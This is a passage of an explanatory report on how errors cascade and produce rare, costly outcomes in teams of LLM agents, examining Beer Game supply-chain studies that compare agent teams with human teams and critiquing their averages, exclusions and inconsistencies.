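# Cascading failures and tail risks in systems of interacting LLM agents

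## Agent systems, the Beer Game and the measurement of rare losses

Systems of interacting LLM agents are groups of AI programs, each built on a large language model (LLM), whose outputs or actions affect one another. Developers build them to write software, answer customers, search for information and order stock. In a cascading failure, one agent's error or action causes further errors or actions by other agents. Tail risk is the danger from rare outcomes with the largest losses. A team of agents can do well on average and still produce an occasional run (one complete attempt at a task) that costs several times the average.

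### LLM agents and how they connect

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. By itself, it only produces text. An LLM agent is a language model inside a software loop in which it repeatedly observes a situation, decides what to do and acts, often through software tools. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes the software around the model. One part turns the model's text into actions, such as running code or sending an order, and another feeds the results back to the model. Memory modules keep information from earlier steps for use in later ones.

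The model generates its words partly at random, so an agent may act differently when it faces the same situation twice. This variation is called decision noise. An agent's ability is also uneven in ways that are hard to predict. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves expert coding problems but fails on a basic web page, so success on one task is a poor guide to whether an agent will make errors on the next.

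A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system by its agents, their shared environment, its topology (who passes information to whom) and a policy for how to combine results and when to stop.

In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next, so four agents need three links. In a star, the workers exchange messages only with an orchestrator, an agent that sees the whole system and hands out information or tasks. In a full mesh, every agent talks to every other, usually in rounds of debate, so four agents need six links. Independent agents each work alone, and a final step merges the results. These patterns also have other names. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), for instance, a study of how errors spread, pairs "layered" with the chain, "centralized"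 with the star and "decentralized" with the mesh.

Topology affects how errors build up, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tracks cumulative error step by step and reports that it rises steadily in chains and more slowly in stars and meshes. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task and topology with the same tools and computing budget. They report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with an orchestrator by 4.4. These factors estimate the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The independent design was also deliberately weak, since its final step joined the answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

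The task mattered at least as much. Teams with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can look into different documents in parallel. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent agents scored 70% lower. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. The models tested, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, so the percentages may differ for newer models.

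Different topologies also tend to fail in different ways. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared failure labels across 851 records of agent teams. Chains tended to lose information as it passed from agent to agent. In stars, the orchestrator's standard for checking work drifted away from what the workers were doing. Where agents wrote to a shared message board, later readers reinterpreted earlier instructions. Those records contained no meshes, but in additional records, mesh agents waited for one another or confused their roles. The software framework, rather than the topology, might have explained these differences, so the authors also built all four structures inside one framework, and the pattern held at least qualitatively.

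### The rules of the Beer Game

The MIT Beer Game, which dates from the 1960s, is a classroom simulation of a supply chain. It is a chain in the sense above, with orders travelling one way and goods the other. Four players take the roles of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, each player decides only how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain or, for the factory, how many to brew. Every case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and every backorder, a case that a player owes but cannot yet ship, costs 1.00 a week. The players all aim to minimise the chain's total cost, but they may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

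The game is difficult because of its delays. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives LLM agents a version in which an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Beer that a player has ordered but not yet received, called pipeline inventory, is easy to forget because it costs the player nothing in transit and isn't on the shelf.

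An example shows the effect of forgetting goods already on order. A retailer has 12 cases in stock, sells 4 a week and orders 4 a week. From week 5 on, customers buy 8 cases a week. Each week the delivery arrives, the retailer serves the customers and then places an order. A forgetful retailer orders the number of cases sold that week plus any shortfall in stock below 12. A careful retailer adds the goods already on order to the stock, then orders the number of cases sold that week plus any shortfall in that total below 20, its level before demand rose.

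| Week | Customers buy | Delivery | Left in stock | Forgetful: already on order | Forgetful: new order | Careful: already on order | Careful: new order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 28 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The two retailers have the same stock throughout, because nothing they order after the jump can arrive before week 8. They also place the same first order. Their orders first differ in week 6, when the careful retailer sees that 16 cases are coming and orders only what customers bought, while the forgetful one orders again to fill a gap that the last order already covers. Over the four weeks, customers buy 32 cases, the careful retailer orders 36, and the forgetful one orders 64.

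If the wholesaler could always ship in full, the careful retailer's stock would settle at 4 cases. The forgetful retailer's stock would climb to 32 cases by week 11, costing 16.00 a week instead of 2.00. That retailer would place no orders from week 10 to week 13, so the wholesaler would receive none from week 11 to week 14. In the actual game, the wholesaler also starts with 12 cases. It would have ordered only 4 cases a week before the forgetful retailer's larger orders arrived, so it would be 8 cases short in week 7 and 24 short in week 8. Deliveries would come late, and a retailer who considers only the stock on hand would then order even more.

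### The bullwhip effect

The growth in the variability of orders from the shop back to the factory is the bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues write it as a ratio for each player within a single run:

bullwhip ratio = variance over time of the orders a player places ÷ variance over time of the orders that player receives

A ratio above 1 means amplification. For weeks 4 to 8 of the example, the variance of customer purchases is 2.56. The careful retailer's orders have a variance of 6.4 and the forgetful retailer's 29.44, which gives ratios of 2.5 and 11.5. Even the careful retailer amplifies a sudden jump, because it raises its sales forecast and refills its stock in the same week. The ratios multiply along the chain, so three players in a row with a ratio of 2 turn a variance of 1 into 8.

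Human players do neglect the pipeline. Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, established this with the game itself, and Sterman (1987) sets out the numbers in a working paper of the same title. He modelled each player's order as

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

and never below zero. Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the pipeline that the player takes into account. The forgetful retailer above has β = 0 and the careful one β = 1. Among 44 players, students and executives, β averaged 0.34. Sterman compares ignoring the pipeline to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

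Teams' costs averaged ten times those the same rule produces with well-chosen settings, and the variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retail orders. One factory player, with β = 0, raised orders to 50 cases a week in response to distributor orders of 20, and ended up with 69 cases in stock. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch customer demand, they drew large swings, although demand had changed only once.

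Lack of information explains at most part of the bullwhip effect. Sterman's players did not know what customers would order, and the jump in demand surprised them. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all 44 players that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and left this on the board throughout. Their game also excluded the usual operational causes of the effect, which are bulk ordering, price changes and rationing of scarce goods. In theory, each player should then pass on the orders received, and the bullwhip should vanish. But the variance of orders still rose in 82% of the steps from one player to the next, with ratios of 1.73, 2.11 and 1.48, close to those in Sterman's data. All 44 players gave the pipeline less weight than the stock on hand. In a second experiment, everyone could see everyone's stock, which reduced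 the swings, but 42 of 44 players still underweighted the pipeline.

### Measuring the rare, costly run

Averages can't tell a steady team from an erratic one. Take two invented teams that each play the same game ten times, with these total costs:

- Team A: 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120
- Team B: 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 80, 80, 85, 85, 300

Both average 100. Team B is cheaper than that nine times out of ten and then has one run at three times the average.

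The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it expresses the spread between runs as a share of the average cost. It does not distinguish unusually cheap runs from unusually expensive ones. The 90% quantile, or 90th percentile, is the lowest cost that at least 90% of runs do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of cases with the highest losses, such as the worst 5%.

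| Measure | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Coefficient of variation | 12% | 67% |
| 90th percentile | 115 | 85 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 117.5 | 192.5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 120 | 300 |

The 90th percentile doesn't reflect how much Team B's bad run cost, because that run lies beyond the cutoff. The percentile would still be 85 if the run had cost 3,000, so Team B looks like the safer choice by this measure. CVaR includes the run because it averages all the costs in the tail.

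Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, found the same problem with real workloads. They had a language model write rules for accepting or rejecting requests to a graphics processor, and varied the score used to select the rules. Rules selected on average performance beat the existing first-come, first-served rule by 29.8% on average, but did worse on 7.5% of request streams and were 9.2% worse over the worst 5% of streams. The losses were mostly in short streams, where the rules rejected low-value requests in favour of better ones that never came. Selecting on either the 95th percentile or CVaR reduced the average gain to 12.3%, less than half as much, but over the worst 5% of streams the percentile rules beat the existing rule by 4.1% and the CVaR rules beat it by 6.0%.

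Estimating CVaR takes many runs, since the worst 10% of ten runs is a single run. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 26% chance of appearing in thirty runs, so a short experiment can easily miss the most important failure.

Under a bell curve, outcomes quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. About one run in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in 32,000 lies more than four above. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve with the same centre. Power laws are the best-known example. Team B's run at 300 is consistent with a heavy tail, but ten runs are too few to establish one.

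### How a small error becomes a large failure

The first error in a cascade is called the seed error. Reid and colleagues give the example of an invented manufacturer where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. The later agents' only mistake is accepting the number. Reid and colleagues argue that this is typical, because an LLM agent tends to treat another agent's output as a valid premise where a person might question it.

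In that failure, a wrong statement spreads through the system as agents copy it or build on it. The figure is ten times too high from the start and can cause harm even if the error never grows.

Growth works differently. In the Beer Game, nobody has to say anything false. A wholesaler who receives an order for 20 cases has received a genuine order, so checking its accuracy would reveal no error. The harm comes from delay and feedback, which can turn a single slightly high order into a much larger one later and further up the chain.

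A large failure can also have a shared cause, without any cascade. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents, all built on the same language model, that miss a new kind of fraud because the model misreads a certain turn of phrase. No agent misleads another, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. This is correlated failure, and it makes the worst outcomes far more likely. If five agents each miss 10% of frauds, all five miss the same fraud once in 100,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they miss exactly the same frauds.

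Cutting the links between agents would stop errors from spreading or growing from one agent to the next, but it would not prevent failures with a shared cause. Unconnected agents that run on the same model can still all be wrong at the same time.

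## Agent teams and human teams in the same supply chain game

In the Beer Game, some teams of LLM agents run the supply chain at lower cost than teams of students do. Long and colleagues (May 2026) reported savings of up to 80%. The software company Happily.ai (2026) reported the reverse in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, a small test of its own in which agent teams cost 2.6 times as much as human teams. The results differ mostly because the agents were compared with different groups of people. The 80% figure also depends on how one averages a few very uneven human results.

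### The Georgia Tech comparison

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to an agent, all running the same language model. Every week, each agent received a short prompt listing its stock, its backorders, the order that had just come in, its last order and its last delivery, and it answered with the number of cases to order. In the basic version, the agents exchanged no other information. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times, with customers buying 4 cases a week at first and 8 from week 5 on.

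The human results come from classes at Georgia Tech in April 2024 and April 2025, where more than 100 students played in 12 teams. The data include a 20-week cost for all 12 teams and a 25-week cost for the seven teams from 2024. Long and colleagues excluded one 20-week result and one 25-week result as anomalies.

| Team | Mean cost over 20 weeks |
| --- | --- |
| Human teams | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
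| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Best agent configuration | 652 |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, small OpenAI models from 2025 and 2024, both played without help. The best configuration used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with an orchestrator that told all four agents what customers were buying and a limit on what each agent could spend on orders. That configuration's mean cost is 80% below the human mean, which is the source of the headline figure. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, had reported a best saving of 67% the year before, using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with similar help.

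### Eleven uneven human results

An appendix to the paper lists the human costs team by team. Rounded to whole numbers, the eleven 20-week results behind the human mean are:

696, 854, 868, 1,050, 1,091, 1,735, 2,025, 4,733, 6,259, 7,183, 8,785

Seven of the eleven teams kept costs at about 2,000 or less. The other four lost control of the chain and account for 76% of the total cost. The mean of 3,207 falls in the gap between the two groups, and no team came close to it. The median is 1,735.

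GPT-5 mini's mean cost of 2,142 is 33% below the human mean but 23% above the human median, and seven of the eleven human teams had lower costs than that average. Comparing its mean with the human median is slightly unfair, because agent costs probably have a long upper tail too, and a typical GPT-5 mini run may well cost less than the mean. The paper gives only means for the agents' 20-week games, so the medians can't be compared.

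Long and colleagues excluded a human run with a cost of 208,920. Customers buy only 144 cases in the whole 20-week game, but to reach that cost, the chain would need more than 10,000 backorders in an average week, or more than 20,000 cases in stock. Somebody presumably ordered thousands of cases by mistake, as a joke or in panic, but Long and colleagues don't explain it. Including the run raises the human mean to about 20,350 and barely changes the median.

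| Human benchmark | Cost | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini | Best configuration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of 11 teams | 3,207 | 33% lower | 121% higher | 80% lower |
| Mean of all 12 teams | 20,350 | 89% lower | 65% lower | 97% lower |
| Median of 11 teams | 1,735 | 23% higher | 309% higher | 62% lower |
| Median of all 12 teams | 1,880 | 14% higher | 277% higher | 65% lower |

Whether GPT-4o mini's costs are twice those of the human teams or a third of them therefore depends on a single human game. Leaving that game out favoured the humans, so it did not inflate the headline result. But the omission fits poorly with the study's main warning, that agents have rare, very costly runs. An agent run that cost 208,920 would have been the study's most important finding.

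In another case, from the 25-week games, one team had spent 6,259 by week 20 and 79,879 by week 25, and Long and colleagues dropped the second figure. The six results they kept range from 1,583 to 14,755. The worst of 30 GPT-5 mini runs of that length cost 8,644. So the most extreme failures in these data are human, even after the exclusions. However, the two spreads measure different things, because the human results come from different groups of people and the agent results come from one model playing the same game repeatedly.

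Which average to use depends on the purpose. A firm that operates many supply chains pays for the disasters as well as the ordinary runs, so it should care about the mean. But when a few results dominate the total, a small sample gives a poor estimate of the mean. A 95% confidence interval for the human mean, based on the eleven results, runs from about 1,200 to 5,200, which includes GPT-5 mini's 2,142. Without the most expensive of the eleven teams, GPT-5 mini's saving shrinks from 33% to 19%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether GPT-5 mini agents or students do better. The evidence for the best configuration is stronger, since its mean is below the cost of even the cheapest human team.

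### Who had help, and who had practice

Only the basic agent teams played under the same conditions as the students, though Long and colleagues write that the conditions were identical. In the best configuration, all four agents knew what customers were buying, and the software stopped them from overspending. The students had neither advantage. Extra information helped Croson and Donohue's players, so it might have helped the students too.

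The help made little difference for the Qwen model, whose mean cost without it was 728, already 77% below the human mean. Llama 4 Maverick's costs were 35% lower than the human teams' without help and 67% lower with it, so nearly half of the saving in the earlier article came from assistance that the students did not get.

The paper lists 20-week costs for 23 agent configurations, and its headline "up to" figure compares the cheapest of them with the average human team. Each mean comes from 30 runs, so luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the researchers found the best configuration by trying many on the same game, with the same single jump in demand, and it might not be the best in another game.

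The models may also have learned the game's lesson in training, while most students meet the game for the first time in class. The prompt identifies the game as the Beer Distribution Game, a standard exercise that many textbooks and web pages describe, often with the demand pattern. Knowing the lesson is clearly not enough by itself, given how badly GPT-4o mini did.

The human players were business undergraduates, according to the earlier article. Long and colleagues answer the objection that students are a weak benchmark by saying that a substantial body of research finds similar Beer Game results for students and experienced managers, and they cite three studies, including Croson and Donohue's. Sterman's players, who included executives, also did badly. This is a reasonable defence of using students as stand-ins for managers who are new to the game, but it doesn't cover people who have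 practised it or justify the paper's later references to "human experts". A firm's alternative to an LLM agent is also usually a planner with ordering software, rather than an unaided person.

As of September 2026, the paper also contained several inconsistencies that bear on the comparison:

- The text credits the savings of 77% and 80% to Qwen-3 4B, a model with built-in reasoning. The appendix lists those results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without it. This matters because the authors attribute the agents' success largely to reasoning.
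- The appendix gives 6,739 as the mean human cost over 25 weeks, but the six results it lists average 6,239.
- GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini have exactly the same mean cost, 7,093, which suggests a copying error.
- The text describes the costs of many older models as an order of magnitude above those of human teams. The highest mean in the appendix, 11,743 for Llama 3.3 70B, is 3.7 times the human mean.
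- The authors describe eleven runs by teams of four to eight students, which makes 88 students at most, and yet more than 100 in total.

None of these reverses the result. But until the authors correct the first one, it is unclear which model holds the record.

### Order swings in people and in agents

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people on the size of their order swings instead of their costs. (A short version, *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, appeared at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents.) The study uses the random customer demand of Croson and Donohue's game and examines what happens when team members differ in ability. The weaker agents were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and the stronger ones were the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Within each model family, a team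 had four weak agents, four strong agents, or three weak agents and a strong one in one of the four roles. Each kind of team played 32 games of 20 weeks.

Every kind of team showed the bullwhip effect and neglected goods already on order. Jiang and colleagues fitted a regression like Sterman's and found that the agents in all the teams, whichever model they ran on, reacted less to goods on order than to stock on hand.

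Teams of four strong agents had lower costs than teams of four weak ones, at 487 against 751 for the DeepSeek models and 567 against 642 for the GPT models. When only the wholesaler, distributor or factory was a strong agent, it lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total above that of the all-weak team. The paper attributes this to the stronger agent reacting more skilfully to orders that are already distorted, and so passing on larger swings. It also describes the agents as self-interested, but the experiment partly built this in by giving each agent the goal of minimising its own costs rather than the whole chain's.

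Jiang and colleagues took their human benchmark from Davis and colleagues' 2023 replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment, with players at the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They conclude that the agents' orders varied much less than people's. The table shows the variance of orders over time when players saw only their own position.

| Players | Mean variance | Median variance |
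| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 |
| People, Dallas | 8,434 | 20 |
| People, Madison | 1,148 | 31 |

The means overwhelmingly support the conclusion, but the medians hardly do. The typical player in Dallas had a lower order variance than the typical GPT-4.1 agent. The people differ from the agents because a few players placed enormous orders, as in the Georgia Tech classes. A few such players can even reverse the apparent effect of an experiment. When the Madison players could see the whole chain's stock, their median variance fell from 31 to 20, but the mean rose from 1,148 to 4,647.

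Part of the gap may also come from the length of the games. The agents played for 20 weeks, while *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which worked from the same replication, describes the human experiment as lasting 48 weeks. That would give human orders more time to run out of control. Jiang and colleagues report no human costs, so their results can't show whether the agents or the humans would have run the chain more cheaply.

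Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could replace human subjects by giving 11 models the instructions from nine published experiments in operations management and checking whether they showed the same effects as people. None of the models used a reasoning mode. Most reproduced most of the effects, but the Beer Game result was among the hardest to reproduce. In that game, people's orders swing less when all players can see each other's stock. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced this effect, although an appendix also gives a qualifying result for Llama 3.3 70B. When players in the GPT-4 teams could see each other's stock, the retailer's and wholesaler's orders swung less, but the distributor's and factory's swung more.

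This count is stricter than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues accepted an effect only if chance alone would produce one as large less than 1% of the time. By Jiang and colleagues' figures, the human players would also have failed that test, in the original experiment (2.8%) and in the replication (4.8% in Madison and 22.1% in Dallas). Three of Jiang and colleagues' four uniform agent teams would have failed it too. A looser threshold would not change the result for GPT-4 and some of the Qwen models, though, because sharing information made their orders more variable.

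Zhang and colleagues also compared the full distribution of answers from models and people, which bears more directly on rare losses. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to shift to match the other. All 11 models differed substantially from people. For Llama 3.3 70B in the Beer Game, more than 70% of the distance came from the spread of the answers rather than their average. In the inventory experiment they examine most closely, people's answers covered a wide range, while the models kept returning to a few numbers.

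The written reasoning of Llama 3.3 70B suggests why. Faced with uncertainty, the model often settled on one quantity and repeated it, while people kept adjusting and overshooting. That may be one reason Jiang and colleagues' agents rarely placed very large orders. It also means researchers can't fill the gaps in the human data with simulated players, because these would leave out the rare, extreme behaviour that determines the human mean.

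### Why Happily.ai found the opposite

Happily.ai compared four agent teams with two human teams in June 2026. Demand again rose from 4 to 8 in week 5, and nobody could communicate with the other roles. Holding and backorder costs were twice those of the MIT game. After 32 weeks, costs averaged 4,709 for the agent teams and 1,814 for the human teams. The agents produced a textbook bullwhip effect. Their largest weekly order averaged 16 cases for retailers and 59 for factories, compared with 9 and 18 for human retailers and factories. One agent factory ordered 80 cases in a week. One agent distributor's stock peaked at 150 cases, while no person held more than 39.

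The page presents this as a test of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model at the time, but a smaller, faster model that the company does not name placed all the orders. Opus designed the experiment and wrote the software to run it. This division of work also weakens the company's claim that the agents knew more than the people did, because Opus had read the game's entire source code, including when demand would jump, while each ordering agent saw only its own position.

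Happily.ai attributes the result to the agents' isolation from one another, but the human players were also banned from talking. The company offers the hypothesis that people in the same room may still pick up a calmer pace from each other. It has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells a service that measures how information moves between employees, and the page ends with an offer of a free trial.

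The company's benchmark puts the two studies on one scale. Under this benchmark, which the company calls steady ordering, every player passes on the order just received. This costs 1,472 over 32 weeks, or 736 at the MIT game's rates. Applying the same rule to a 20-week game gives 424, assuming orders, shipments and brewing are each delayed by two weeks. Long and colleagues give "2-2-2 lead times" for their 20-week games, which presumably means the same thing. However, their sample prompt has orders arriving after one week, which would make steady ordering cheaper. All costs in the table are at the MIT game's rates.

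| Team | Weeks | Mean cost | Steady ordering | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgia Tech students | 20 | 3,207 | 424 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 2,142 | 424 | 5.1 |
| Best agent configuration | 20 | 652 | 424 | 1.5 |
| Happily.ai's agents | 32 | 2,355 | 736 | 3.2 |
| Happily.ai's human teams | 32 | 907 | 736 | 1.2 |

By this measure, Happily.ai's agents did better than GPT-5 mini in the study by Long and colleagues. They lost because the human teams they faced were far better than the Georgia Tech students. The median student team's cost, 1,735, was about four times that of steady ordering, while Happily.ai's human teams had costs only 23% above steady ordering.

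Practice is the most likely reason. Happily.ai acknowledges that some of its players had played before, and a player who has seen a backlog turn into a glut knows to wait. Luck may also have played a part, since there were only two human teams and the company did not select them at random. In the Georgia Tech data, five of the eleven student teams had costs below 1,100, so getting two good teams by chance would not be surprising.

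The other differences between the studies probably matter less. Both used simple prompts, and Happily.ai's agents carried no strategy over from one week to the next. The company concedes that a reasoning model or a better prompt might have done much better, and the Qwen results suggest that it's right. The longer game also worsened its agents' results, since a 20-week game would have ended before most of their costs built up. All the teams stayed close to steady ordering for the first ten weeks, and the agents' costs began to climb steeply only around week 12. Between weeks 32 and 36, their average cost grew by another 1,143, about twice the weekly rate up to then.

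The 80% is less impressive when compared with steady ordering, a rule that needs no intelligence and would have beaten the best agent configuration and every student team. Steady ordering does well partly because demand changes only once, so players benefit from doing very little. Sterman's players had likewise lost badly to a simple ordering rule. To beat typical human players at the Beer Game, an agent mainly has to avoid overreacting.

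### Newer models

The models that placed orders in the studies by Long, Jiang and Zhang and their colleagues all date from 2025 or earlier. A search of one large preprint archive in early December 2026 found no comparison of human teams with teams of late-2026 frontier models in a supply chain task, though companies may have published tests elsewhere.

Two recent benchmarks come close to comparing agent teams with human teams in the same game. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes a 25-week Beer Game in which demand jumps from 100 to 400 units, but a model plays only one of the four roles and fixed formulas play the rest. It therefore tests how well one agent copes with predictable partners, not how agents interact. *MANGO Arena* (2026) has whole teams of agents run a supply chain through disruptions dealt on cards. In planned classroom sessions, student teams at Bowling Green State University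 will play the same cards under the same rules. As of November 2026, the sessions had ethics approval, but there were no human results.

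## What makes some agent teams cheaper than others

In the Beer Game, the choice of language model affected a team's average cost more than anything else Long and colleagues varied, including what the agents knew, how the prompt described the goal and how much the agents could spend. Better information or wording can cut the costs of a team using an older model nearly as much as upgrading the model would, but a change that helps one model may do little for another or even raise its costs.

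The table gives mean costs over 30 games of 20 weeks. The percentages compare each cost with that of the same model without help.

| Model | No help | Agents know current customer demand | Reworded goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 (−38%) | 3,956 (−44%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 | – | 4,734 (−33%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 (−18%) | 2,620 (+22%) |
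| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 (−25%) | 1,758 (−15%) |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 (−7%) | 1,236 (+70%) |

### The model

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. The small Qwen model's costs were about 65% lower than those of either GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 could not play properly. They broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases, and the paper lists no costs for them.

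Long and colleagues explain the ranking largely by reasoning ability. They class GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and the Qwen model as reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. They had already called Llama 4 Maverick an advanced reasoning model in their earlier article. But Meta released Llama 4 Maverick without a reasoning mode, and the Qwen model has none either if the appendix names it correctly. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is certainly a reasoning model, but it was one of the two rule-breakers. That leaves GPT-5 mini as the only clear success for reasoning, and it differs from GPT-4o mini in many other ways.

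Size doesn't explain the ranking either, since the Qwen model is the smallest. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in total. Long and colleagues describe it as more lightweight than its predecessor because its full name includes "17B" where the older model's has "70B", but 17 billion is only the number of parameters it uses for each word.

Jiang and colleagues provide a better test of whether reasoning lowers costs, because DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 share an architecture. Teams of R1 agents had lower costs than teams of V3 agents, and GPT-5 teams had lower costs than GPT-4.1 teams. But the prompts asked every agent to reason step by step, so the weaker models did some reasoning too, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data may have contributed. Reasoning probably lowers costs, but there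 is little evidence that it accounts for savings of 70% or 82%.

Knowledge of supply chain theory seems to matter less. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a searchable library of textbooks and training material. The library raised the model's scores on two professional exams from 56% to 78% and from 68% to 82%, enough to pass both, but cut its costs by only 2% to 16% in five 12-round versions of the Beer Game. In four of the five, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 did better without the library than the smaller model did with it. The paper doesn't report how many games these costs are based on, so the smaller differences may be luck.

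### What the agents know

In the simplest form of information sharing, an orchestrator tells all four agents how much customers are buying this week. A wholesaler that receives an order for 20 cases can then see, for example, that customers bought only 8. Sharing this information lowered costs for every model that Long and colleagues tested, by 7% to 38%. The drop for GPT-4o mini is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could account for the difference for GPT-5 mini and the Qwen model, assuming costs vary as much between 20-week games as between 25-week games.

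GPT-4o mini gained much more from a fuller report, which included five weeks of customer demand history and an analysis of how volatile that demand was. Its cost fell by 69%, to 2,171, almost exactly GPT-5 mini's cost without help. The agents received the history and the analysis together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

Long and colleagues report that the same material made stronger models do worse than when they were given only current demand, and suggest that it distracted the agents. They also report that sharing stock levels or pipeline inventory helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect. They give no figures for either finding, so it's hard to judge how much harm the extra information did.

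Jiang and colleagues' results also conflict with the finding about stock levels. When their agents could see each other's stock and backorders, the mean variance of orders fell by 31% to 56% in teams of identical agents. Sharing this information also solved the problem of the lone strong agent that lowers its own costs but raises the chain's. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues' agents knew from the start how customer demand varied and lacked only the other players' stock levels, while Long and colleagues' agents lacked the demand figures as well.

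Real firms may not want to show their stock to a whole supply chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, a three-page paper for the AAMAS conference, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested sharing between just two neighbours (retailer and wholesaler, wholesaler and distributor, or distributor and factory). The teams ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B or Llama 3.1-8B, and each set-up ran 32 times. They report that sharing within one pair brought benefits comparable to sharing across the whole chain. If so, two firms could get most of the benefit without waiting for the rest. But the paper gives no variances for this comparison, and it measures order swings rather than costs, which can rise even when orders are steady. For example, an agent that orders 2 cases every week has no order variance, but its backlog keeps growing if demand is higher than that.

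The same paper reports a way to improve a weak team without replacing every agent. When DeepSeek or Qwen agents replaced the two information-sharing agents in teams of four Llama agents, order swings came close to those of an all-Qwen team. This is consistent with the group's larger study, where a lone strong agent did harm, because that agent had only distorted orders to go on, while the two replacements could see each other's position.

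### How the prompt describes the goal

Long and colleagues also changed the agents' goal from minimising total costs to minimising "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". The two goals are practically the same, because the total cost in this game is already a weighted sum of backorders and stock, but the new wording cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 44% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 33%. The 33% is doubtful because GPT-4.1 mini's starting cost may be a copying error.

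They write that rewording had a negligible effect on more advanced models, but the costs in their appendix don't support this. After rewording, GPT-5 mini's cost rose from 2,142 to 2,620, or 22%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15%. The Qwen model's rose by 70%, the largest percentage change for any model. Assuming again that 20-week costs vary like 25-week ones, chance could explain the changes for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. It can't plausibly explain the Qwen increase, which is about seven times its standard error.

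The wording also changes how much an upgrade appears to be worth. GPT-5 mini costs 70% less than GPT-4o mini with the original goal but only 34% less with the reworded one, because the rewording improves the older model's results and worsens the newer one's. A firm that tunes its prompt on one model would have to test it again before moving to another.

### Forgotten orders and panic

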